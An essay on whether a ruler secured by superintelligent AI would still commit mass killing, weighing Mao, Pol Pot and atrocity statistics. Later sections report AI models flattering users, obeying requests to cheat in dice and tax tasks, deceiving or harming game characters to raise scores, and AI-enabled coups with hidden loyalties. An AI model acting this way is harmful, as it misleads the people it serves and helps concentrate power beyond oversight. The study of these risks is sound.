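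On this view, more time to think might not help. A fanatic may not want to consult a perfectly honest AI adviser, because the truth would show that his life's work was a crime. He most wants events to prove him right, and an AI that served his wishes might rearrange the world to fit his beliefs.

The same writers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment to see how common such wishes are, and kept the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. In each country, between 11 and 25 per cent agreed that somebody should create a hell and also said that at least one person in a hundred deserved to suffer forever. The survey is weak evidence of what anyone would do, because the questions were strange and abstract and many people contradicted themselves. But it suggests that the wish to punish with no practical purpose is not confined to a few unusually cruel people.

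Critics of the fanaticism argument say that conquest needs no ideology. The Mongols and the European colonisers killed vast numbers of people because they were much stronger than their victims, and these critics think doctrine has often accompanied such killing without causing it. This is a fair objection to blaming fanaticism for mass killing throughout history, but it is less convincing about a ruler whom AI has made rich and safe. A conqueror who wants territory or tribute might stop when he has enough, but someone who wants to rid the world of a class or a faith has reason to continue while any of its members are left.

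### Checking the count of atrocities

The case against fanaticism also rests on a count of deaths. Its proponents list 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst killed 181 million, and the proponents judge fanaticism to have been a major cause of all but two, the First World War and the rule of Belgium's King Leopold II over the Congo. They also attribute 174 million deaths, or 69 per cent, to fanatical governments and movements.

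These figures seem inconsistent, since 174 million is only 65 per cent of 266 million. The difference arises because deaths were sorted by motive only for episodes with more than 500,000 dead, which total 253 million. Whether to count famines is a bigger question. These figures leave out the Great Leap famine, with about 30 million deaths, and the famines of British India, with 25 to 30 million. The table shows how the share changes when both are included, using 30 million for each.

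| What the total includes | All deaths (millions) | Deaths by fanatics (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes above 500,000 deaths | 253 | 174 | 69% |
| All 116 episodes, with none of the smaller ones fanatical | 266 | 174 | 65% |
| Episodes above 500,000, plus both famines, with the Leap as fanatical | 313 | 204 | 65% |
| The same, with neither famine as fanatical | 313 | 174 | 56% |

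The arithmetic holds up well, since fanatics account for more than half of the deaths in every version, but the classifications are much less secure. The people who made them say that they are not historians and are unsure about many cases, and their rules are uneven. They include the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse, and they include deaths from hunger and disease in three nineteenth-century cases where the records are poor. They exclude the Great Leap Forward because they regard the deaths as an unintended result of delusional ideas about farming, but that fits the first winter much better than the second, when Mao already knew that millions of people had been short of food.

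They class the Great Leap as an accident. They count the rest of Mao's rule among the cases where fanaticism was unmistakably involved, and they think fanaticism was plausibly the most important single cause of the Cultural Revolution. They also draw examples of fanatical thinking from Democratic Kampuchea, and cite its torture prison as a place where the suffering seemed to exceed any practical purpose.

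Historians estimate that Mao's campaigns, excluding the famine, killed between about two million and ten million people. Even with some two million deaths in Cambodia added, the total is well under a tenth of the 174 million. Much of the rest comes from wars, above all the Second World War and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which the fanatics were fighting enemies who could destroy them. So although the count is good evidence that fanatics are dangerous, it is poor evidence that they remain dangerous when they are safe.

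The label "fanatic" can also be applied too broadly. One critic raised Indonesia, where anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66 with encouragement from Western governments that claimed to stand for freedom. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had driven the killing. That may be true, but if communists and anti-communists both count as fanatics when they kill on this scale, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Van der Maat's warning about circular reasoning applies here too.

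A statistical study of the same two centuries offers some independent support. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran 2021) assumes that groups commit atrocities to gain territory, and that a shared identity makes them readier to do so. Using data from 1800 to 2020, it finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. A ruler with unlimited wealth might lose the material motive and keep only the hostility based on identity, and the data cannot show how much killing would remain.

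### The case that safety would make him better

In 2026, a contributor to the debate argued that complete security would improve most rulers. The contributor reasoned that most people wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances strongly affect how people behave and, in time, what sort of people they become. On this view, competition and danger make people worse, while safety makes them better.

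No ruler in history has been safe, so the pattern that power seems to corrupt may not hold for a ruler secured by AI. Kings and dictators knew that losing power might mean torture or death for themselves and their families, and even the most successful grew old. They also had to take wealth from their subjects because they could get it nowhere else. The main example is late Russian serfdom, in which landowners mostly exploited their serfs for money, and deliberate cruelty seems to have been less common. An owner who treated his serfs generously paid for it out of his own income. A ruler with superintelligent AI could make everybody rich at almost no cost to himself, so he would need only a little goodwill to do it.

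The optimist argues that a ruler's starting values matter less than the decades or centuries he then spends thinking in safety, with critics to listen to and an AI that tells him the truth. The optimist gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good results if one person gains lasting control of superintelligent AI. Considering the people most likely to gain it, the optimist sees a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a truly horrible person does so, with truly horrible results. The optimist would still prefer that nobody built such AI until people understand it better, but thinks that one ruler would be less dangerous than millions of people who could each build new weapons.

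The optimist says these percentages are as unreliable as the intuitions they are meant to replace, found almost no earlier analysis to draw on, and knows about Russian serfdom only from asking AI models. The psychological premise is also about ordinary people in ordinary kinds of safety, and the dispute is over whether it holds for somebody who has won a struggle to rule the world.

The optimist calls a person basically good if that person wishes others more good than ill. By that standard, Mao and Pol Pot could both have considered themselves good, since they thought they were leading the peasants to a better life. But a believer's goodwill doesn't protect people who disagree with him about what is good for them. The optimist acknowledges the danger that a well-meaning ruler could make a huge moral mistake and never correct it, but thinks such a mistake is unlikely to last.

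### Replies to the optimist

The optimist's opponent in that debate thinks that earlier inequalities of power are a fair guide, even if none was complete. Subjects have usually fared worse when their ruler was more powerful and less accountable. Leopold II was a tolerable king to the Belgians while he brutalised the Congolese, so his treatment of people cannot have depended only on his character or sense of safety. Subjects might still be in danger even if a ruler secured by AI did not need forced labour, as Leopold did for rubber. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans, yet it used mass violence against them.

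Even a kind ruler might impose his ideas, for example by trying to "cure" gay people or create a new type of human being. Rulers have long chosen flatterers, and he might also choose an AI that flattered him and lose touch with other people's lives. If several such rulers competed, the ones who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win.

Leopold wanted rubber and the American settlers wanted land, so these examples don't show whether powerful people would commit such violence without greed. An optimist can answer that a ruler with boundless wealth would want neither. The Khmer Rouge and the Chinese villagers who killed landlords' sons are better examples for the pessimist. The sons no longer owned anything worth taking, and the Khmer Rouge gained neither rice nor labour by starving a Cham woman who would not eat pork.

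Other critics doubted that comfort improves people. One argued that people usually change their moral views because something has gone wrong in their lives, so a ruler who can have any pleasure on request may never bother to change his. The critic imagined a three-year-old whose every wish came true and whose mind matured only if he asked for it to. Even a ruler who did ask for guidance might get Confucianism, Christianity or a new creed that an AI had designed to satisfy him, and he would have no particular reason to become tolerant.

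Another critic pointed out that many people today are physically safe but still worry constantly about what others think of them, so a ruler whose life was safe might still punish people for despising him. The optimist agreed that this was a real concern, but thought the easiest way to win approval would be to treat people well, and that even a ruler who had the AI make people admire him would not have to do them much harm.

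China's history gives some support to the idea that leaders learn more from hardship than from comfort. Liu Shaoqi changed his mind about the Great Leap Forward after seeing hunger in a village, and Deng and others who abandoned class struggle after 1978 had been its victims. Mao had no such experience after 1949. Reports of famine in Xinyang shook him in 1960, but within two years he was defending class struggle again.

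### Did Mao become milder as he became safer?

Mao's security in power changed several times in 27 years, so if safety makes rulers gentler, he should have tended to be gentler when he was safer.

| Years | Mao's position | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–53 | Armed enemies at home, war in Korea | At least 712,000 executions, and probably more than a million |
| 1954–57 | No serious threat at home | Executions planned in the tens of thousands a year |
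| 1958–61 | Very secure at first, criticised at Lushan in 1959 | About 30 million, mostly from hunger |
| 1962–65 | Standing damaged, colleagues running the recovery | No mass death on a comparable scale |
| 1966–71 | Main rival removed within months, army mostly obedient | About 1.1 to 1.6 million |
| 1972–76 | In charge, but ageing and worried about his successors | Mass killing largely over |

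The optimist would predict the change between the first two rows, but not the next row, since Mao launched the Great Leap Forward when he was as safe as he had ever been. The Leap still partly supports the optimist, because most of the dead were victims of a failed plan and Mao had not set out to kill them. Security allowed him to attempt something enormous in 1958 with nobody in a position to stop him, though it did not make him cruel.

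The years after 1953 when Mao was weakest were among the least deadly, and the killing began again when he recovered his authority in 1966. But many of the killers were frightened local officials of what Walder calls a harsh regime of military control. The episode therefore shows that making a ruler safe can leave many people below him in danger, but it does not show that safe people kill.

On the whole, Mao did not grow steadily milder or harsher as he became safer, but his beliefs did not soften. Between 1957 and 1966 his search for enemies widened from the old classes to the party's own leaders, and he still defended the Cultural Revolution when he died at 82. His 27 years in power show little sign that security improves people, though that is much less time than the centuries the optimist has in mind, and he spent it among flatterers and possible rivals.

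Pol Pot is less useful for this test because he was never very secure and ruled for less than four years. His government emptied the towns and began executing its defeated enemies in its first days in power, before a period of safety might have calmed it.

### Would a believer who feels safe still see enemies?

Much of the killing in these episodes was aimed at people whom the rulers thought were plotting against them. A guarantee of security would remove that reason if the ruler believed it. Pol Pot would have had no need to attack the Eastern Zone if he had known that So Phim could not overthrow him. But it would be hard to convince such a ruler that he was safe. Leader Maynard argues that ideology shapes what people perceive as a threat. It also shapes whether they trust a guarantee, because a doctrine that treats calm as a sign of hidden enemies gives its believers a reason to doubt that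 they are safe. A ruler might even suspect the AI that protected him.

Mao feared what his successors would do to the revolution, and a guarantee of power for life would not have calmed that fear. A ruler who expected AI to keep him alive indefinitely, or to enforce his wishes after he died, would have less reason for it. That expectation might have removed one of Mao's strongest motives for the Cultural Revolution, which is probably the best argument for optimism to be drawn from his career. But nobody could ever reverse such a ruler's policies, as Deng's generation reversed Mao's.

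A ruler may also object to people who don't threaten him, because the way they live contradicts his plan. The Khmer Rouge objected to the religion of the Cham for this reason. According to E-International Relations, they also strictly censored communication and even "private thought". Some of this made the population easier to control, so it isn't purely evidence of belief. But forcing Muslims to raise pigs and eat pork made the regime no safer. This reason for coercion would remain even if a ruler's power were perfectly guaranteed, and it is hard to reconcile with the optimist's claim that every historical example of suffering they had come across arose mainly from practical needs.

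A secure believer would not necessarily kill millions. A ruler who wants everybody to share his faith, and who has AI that can watch and persuade them, may have gentler methods than a village militia with clubs. China's one-child policy shows how far a government can force its plans on private life without mass killing. An AI-secured believer seems more likely to use that kind of force than to repeat Xinyang or S-21, unless his ideology demands that some group suffer or cease to exist. In that case, neither wealth nor safety would change what he wanted.

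### Learning from rulers who were never safe

No ruler in these episodes had the complete security that the optimist has in mind. Mao still depended on the peasants' grain, the army's loyalty and his own failing body. The episodes therefore cannot refute the claim that complete security would improve a ruler, but they don't support it either. If history cannot be a guide, the claim rests on general psychology and guesswork.

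Rulers differ in how secure they are, and comparing them can at least suggest whether security makes rulers less violent. Van der Maat's link between coups and mass killing fits the view that fear makes rulers dangerous. The killings that revolutionary leaders in Kim's study began after a decade or more in power do not fit it well. Security may also reduce violence only when it is complete, which the historical record cannot test. If a suspicious ruler needs only one possible plotter to stay suspicious, removing most of the danger would change little, while removing all of it might change a great deal.

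The optimist's 1 to 10 per cent is the chance that a horrible person takes control, meaning mainly someone who enjoys cruelty or lacks empathy. For rulers who set out to remake society, a rough starting point is Kim's data, in which at most one in five revolutionary leaders began a mass killing. A future ruler might well be a company executive or an elected president with no such aim, and one in five would then be too high. But for a ruler who does have that aim, lowering the risk from one in five to 10 per cent means assuming that at least half of the leaders who began mass killings did so out of a fear that AI would remove.

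## Which causes and brakes would AI change?

The number of people a ruler kills depends on more than his aims. The Great Leap famine also required false harvest reports and officials willing to search starving people's homes, and it ended partly because the state was running out of grain. Advanced AI would change conditions like these even if the ruler's aims stayed the same. Some of these conditions caused deaths and others limited them, so the effect on the death toll would depend on which ones AI removed.

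### What honest advice could have prevented

The optimist about AI-secured rulers argues that bad information and bad management have killed far more people under dictators than malice has, perhaps ten times as many. This is roughly right for the three episodes, because the Great Leap famine killed far more people than the violence in the other two. The optimist's Soviet example is the "Ryazan miracle" of 1959, when a regional party chief promised Khrushchev three times the usual deliveries of meat. The chief had so many animals slaughtered that the region's farms were crippled for years, and he killed himself in 1960.

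An honest AI adviser might have prevented some of this. It would have had no career to protect, and it could have estimated Xinyang's harvest from satellite images and rainfall records instead of relying on an official who was afraid to give the true figure.

But information helps only if the ruler acts on it. Mao knew of the hunger by April 1959, and that summer he punished Peng Dehuai for criticising the Leap. By the official death rates, about four fifths of the famine's excess deaths came in 1960 and 1961, after both warnings. Still, Mao knew about the hunger long before he knew how many people were dying, and an adviser who had given him the number in the winter of 1959 might have saved millions of lives. But when the reports from Xinyang reached him, the cities were also running short of grain, so it is hard to tell whether the news or the shortage made him act.

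Cambodia gives less reason for optimism about better information. Any farmer could have told the Khmer Rouge leaders that their rice target was impossible, and when Ieng Thirith saw the hunger for herself, she blamed enemy agents. The leaders' unwillingness to believe the facts mattered more than any lack of them.

Caplan argues in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that subjects of totalitarian governments are afraid to pass on bad news, because pointing out a coming disaster sounds like dissent. He thinks a ruling party may accept more and worse disasters in order to control society. He also mentions Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

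A ruler who owned his AI adviser could also retrain it if he disliked its bad news, whereas Mao had to dismiss a defence minister. He might not even need to, because developers train AI systems partly on what users approve of, and users like to be agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. People who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and trusted the AI more.

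The optimist accepts that current AI flatters its users but expects this to fade, because a system that can outplan any human must be able to tell truth from fantasy. A ruler who wanted flattery would then have to ask for it, and he would remember having asked. This is plausible about what the AI would know, but less so about what it would tell him. Mao's officials often knew the true harvest but did not report it. The optimist also concedes that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions, which could lead a ruler to ask for comforting answers.

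Honest AI would probably help a ruler who had made a mistake and wanted to correct it, as Mao did in the spring of 1959 but not after Lushan.

### Obedient machines and local killers

Much of the cruelty in these episodes, such as the killing of a landlord for his trousers, did nothing for the ruler. Machines that did only what the ruler told them would not act on grudges or career ambitions. They would also stop on command, whereas the torture in Inner Mongolia continued for months after Mao's 1968 instruction to avoid forced confessions.

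Using machines to keep order could matter most in a repeat of the Cultural Revolution, in which new local committees did much of the killing as they tried to secure their own positions. A ruler with such machines would not need the committees. S-21 is different because Duch's staff were doing what the leaders wanted, and obedient machines would have done it too.

But human subordinates also sometimes refuse orders. Some Chinese villages only pretended to purge their landlords, and the lenient officials the Khmer Rouge killed in Ta Pun had presumably kept some people alive. Replacing these subordinates with machines could remove this protection, depending on how readily machines carry out orders that people would reject.

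*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study on the subject, studied lying for money rather than violence. Many of its 13 experiments used a die-rolling game in which participants saw ten rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overreporting.

In the first experiments, which measured what people ask for, participants requested cheating more often when they did not have to spell it out. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they had to write exact rules for a machine to follow, about 75 per cent were honest. Among those who instead set a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

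Chinese leaders also often set targets and left the methods to others. Local officials decided how to meet procurement quotas, so nobody in Beijing had to order a commune to starve its members. A ruler secured by AI could likewise set a target without specifying the method, and never learn, or never admit, what the machines had done to reach it.

Further experiments compared how people and AI systems respond to instructions. Participants wrote the instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers passed them to human and AI agents. The human agents could earn a bonus for complying. Nearly all the agents followed honest instructions, but people and AI systems differed when the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible. The summary of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the following shares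 for people and for GPT-4.

| Task | People who obeyed a request for full cheating | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

In the tax task, the money that cheats kept would otherwise have gone to the Red Cross. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also usually obeyed.

The gap grows when an order has to pass through several agents. Suppose three agents must each agree to carry out an instruction, and each decides independently at the rates for die rolls. Three people would all agree about 7 per cent of the time, and three machines about 80 per cent. Real officials do not decide independently, since they watch what happens to those who refuse, but the calculation shows why having many reluctant people between a ruler and his victims can matter.

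Developers can try to make machines refuse. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings, each placed either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. All of them worked well on GPT-4. The three newer models still mostly cheated on the die rolls unless the request ended with a flat ban on misreporting, which a ruler writing his own requests would be unlikely to add.

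These results do not show how AI would respond to an order to kill. The stakes were a few cents, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers train models more strictly against violence than against lying about dice. People may also be more obedient than the table suggests. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* describes an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963, in which each of 40 volunteers at Yale was told to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers believed they were real, and 26 of the 40 went on to the highest level. According to *PAVE* (2026), GPT-3 and GPT-4 reproduced the human pattern when researchers put them in the volunteers' role in 2023.

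Rank also seems to affect AI agents. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), researchers gave two AI agents different status and had one make an unsafe request of the other. Lower-status agents complied more often. Many of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, and another AI judged most of the answers.

An AI model's refusals can also help a ruler. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. A peasant who asked such a model how to hide grain from a search party might get no help. Whoever trains a model decides which orders it rejects, and under an AI-secured ruler that would be the ruler or someone he trusted.

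AI would not necessarily end excess either. *PAVE* also describes a test in which AI agents played 134 text adventure games and deceived or harmed other characters whenever it raised their score. Even without any ambition of its own, a system told to maximise grain deliveries might behave like an ambitious county secretary.

In the three episodes, human refusal saved people in particular places but never stopped a campaign. China's execution quota of 1951 quickly overcame officials' reluctance, and the Khmer Rouge killed and replaced lenient cadres. Where rulers can punish refusal so easily, replacing people with machines would remove only a weak protection, but it would matter more under a government whose officials could still safely refuse.

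### When a ruler no longer needs people

For most of history, rulers have needed their subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight. This need gave rulers a reason to exploit people and a reason to keep them alive. AI that could replace subjects in all these roles would remove both.

Rulers' need to exploit peasants caused most of the deaths in these episodes, because both the Great Leap and the Khmer Rouge's rice plan depended on peasants' labour and grain. A ruler with automated farms and factories would not need grain quotas, and a peasant who hid a sack of rice would do him no harm. The optimist's case is strong here, because the policies that killed the most people would have no purpose for such a ruler.

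Rulers' need for people's work had less effect, but it did restrain them. Mao slowed the executions of 1951 partly to preserve the workforce, and the state's need for grain helped force the retreat from the Great Leap Forward in 1960. A ruler who could replace people's work with AI could let a province starve without losing anything he needed.

In 1960 the need for grain helped stop a famine that the demand for grain had caused. Automation would remove both the cause and the brake, so a fully automated state would be unlikely to cause such a famine. Losing the brake matters mainly for killing unrelated to extraction, such as the killing of landlords' children or of the Cham. Even then, the state's dependence on labour did little to protect these people. Cambodian cadres told "new people" that losing them was no loss, at a time when the government badly needed workers.

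Oil gives a government income that does not depend on most of its people, so oil states offer a rough comparison with a ruler secured by AI. Kuwait's ruling family has shared much of the money with its citizens. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have left most people poor, although the country's income per person has been among the highest in Africa. Neither government has killed on the scale of Mao's since oil production began, so independence from taxpayers does not by itself lead to mass death. But both still need soldiers, foreign buyers and foreign protection, and a ruler secured by AI might need none of them.

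The order in which machines replace people could matter a great deal. If AI took over policing before farming, the ruler would still want the grain but would no longer need to worry about whether his soldiers would collect it. The granary robberies of 1960 gave China's leaders another reason to give way, and automated guards might have let them hold out longer. Partial automation could therefore be more dangerous for a time than no automation or full automation, though nobody has tested this.

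### The ruler's death, his rivals and foreign armies

Caplan thinks totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China ended mainly because of succession. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, even while their policies starved millions, and conditions were fairly good when the reforms began. The system changed because the new leaders would no longer accept the loss of lives and wealth it caused. They had lost faith partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but then it would fall behind its rivals.

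Caplan worries less about surveillance than about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen out sceptics, and drugs that could extend the ruler's life. Stalin and Mao faced no serious revolt even without modern surveillance. In his view, the main threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises through the party, and better cameras would do little to find him. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if life-extending drugs had kept them healthy. But he adds that drugs or genetic engineering might also make people so docile that the ruler could reach his goals with much less brutality.

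Mass killing under Mao had mostly stopped years before he died. If he had lived forever, he might have kept class struggle as doctrine and blocked Deng's reforms without causing another famine or massacre. But the danger of more mass killing would have remained, and China would have lost its chance to remove it.

In an overview of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare argues that war, resistance and the deaths of dictators have brought such regimes down, and that advanced AI could counter all three. A state with a large lead in AI could defeat other countries or threaten them into giving in. It could then watch for any group that was building up power and crush it early. The dictator could also put an AI in charge of the army and the police with instructions to pursue his goals after his death, and use error-correcting copies to keep those goals from drifting.

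Clare and Caplan disagree about whether one country could get far enough ahead in AI to take over the world. Caplan doubted in 2008 that anyone could keep a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Clare thinks there is a significant chance that AI will make lasting rule technically possible, but gives a dictator who tries it only a 5 per cent chance of success, partly because other countries would resist. Clare's rough estimate of the overall risk over the next century is below 1 per cent. Caplan put the chance of a world totalitarian government arising within a thousand years and lasting another thousand at 5 per cent, which doesn't conflict with Clare's estimate because the periods differ.

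Caplan's 5 per cent estimate depends on how many countries remain. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall, and at 25 per cent if only one country is left. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5 per cent would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. He admits that such numbers involve guesswork, but by his estimates other governments are the main protection. Yet Vietnam invaded Cambodia mainly because Pol Pot had attacked it, so an AI-secured ruler who killed only his own subjects might face no invasion even without a military lead.

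AI's effect on rivals inside the government is harder to judge. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson and two colleagues argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work. They describe three dangers: AI systems built to obey one leader, systems whose loyalties others cannot detect, and a small group with sole access to the most powerful systems.

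Hidden loyalties in AI systems could frighten a ruler as well as help him. Pol Pot could move a suspect commander to a desk in Phnom Penh, where he had no troops. A ruler who depended on AI would have to worry about every engineer who had worked on it, because any one of them might have arranged for the whole system to be turned against him, and counting soldiers would not reassure him. If van der Maat is right that fear of colleagues drives mass killing, the most dangerous period may be when a ruler relies on AI but does not yet trust the people who built it.

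### Condition by condition

The entries for the three episodes are based on historical evidence. Most of the entries about AI are conjecture, and the last column marks the exceptions.

| Condition | Great Leap | Cultural Revolution | Democratic Kampuchea | Likely effect of AI | Basis for the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Major cause at first, but Mao persisted after warnings | Forced confessions produced imaginary enemies | Leaders set impossible targets and believed confessions | Better facts for a ruler who wants them, and flattery for one who does not | Evidence of flattery in current models, otherwise conjecture |
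| Local killers with their own motives | Beatings and starvation as punishment | Most deaths | Some, under strong central control | Less unplanned killing if machines keep order | Conjecture |
| Refusal by subordinates | Rare, and punished after Lushan | Did not stop the killing | Leaders killed lenient officials | Weaker still | Experiments on cheating for small sums, conjecture about killing |
| Need for labour and grain, as a reason to exploit | Main cause of the famine | Small part | Main cause of the hunger | Gone after full automation | Conjecture |
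| Need for labour and grain, as a reason to spare | Helped force the retreat | Small part | Weak, and Chinese aid weakened it further | Gone after full automation | Conjecture, with oil states as a rough comparison |
| Rivals at the top | Made it harder to change course | Helped start it, but explains few deaths | Drove many purges | Possibly more fear at first, less once the ruler trusts the AI | Conjecture |
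| The ruler's death | Played no part | Ended the campaign, after most of the killing | Played no part | Weaker as a brake if AI extends his life or enforces his wishes | Conjecture |
| Foreign armies | Played no part | Played no part | Ended the regime | Weaker as a brake only if he has a lasting lead in AI | Conjecture |
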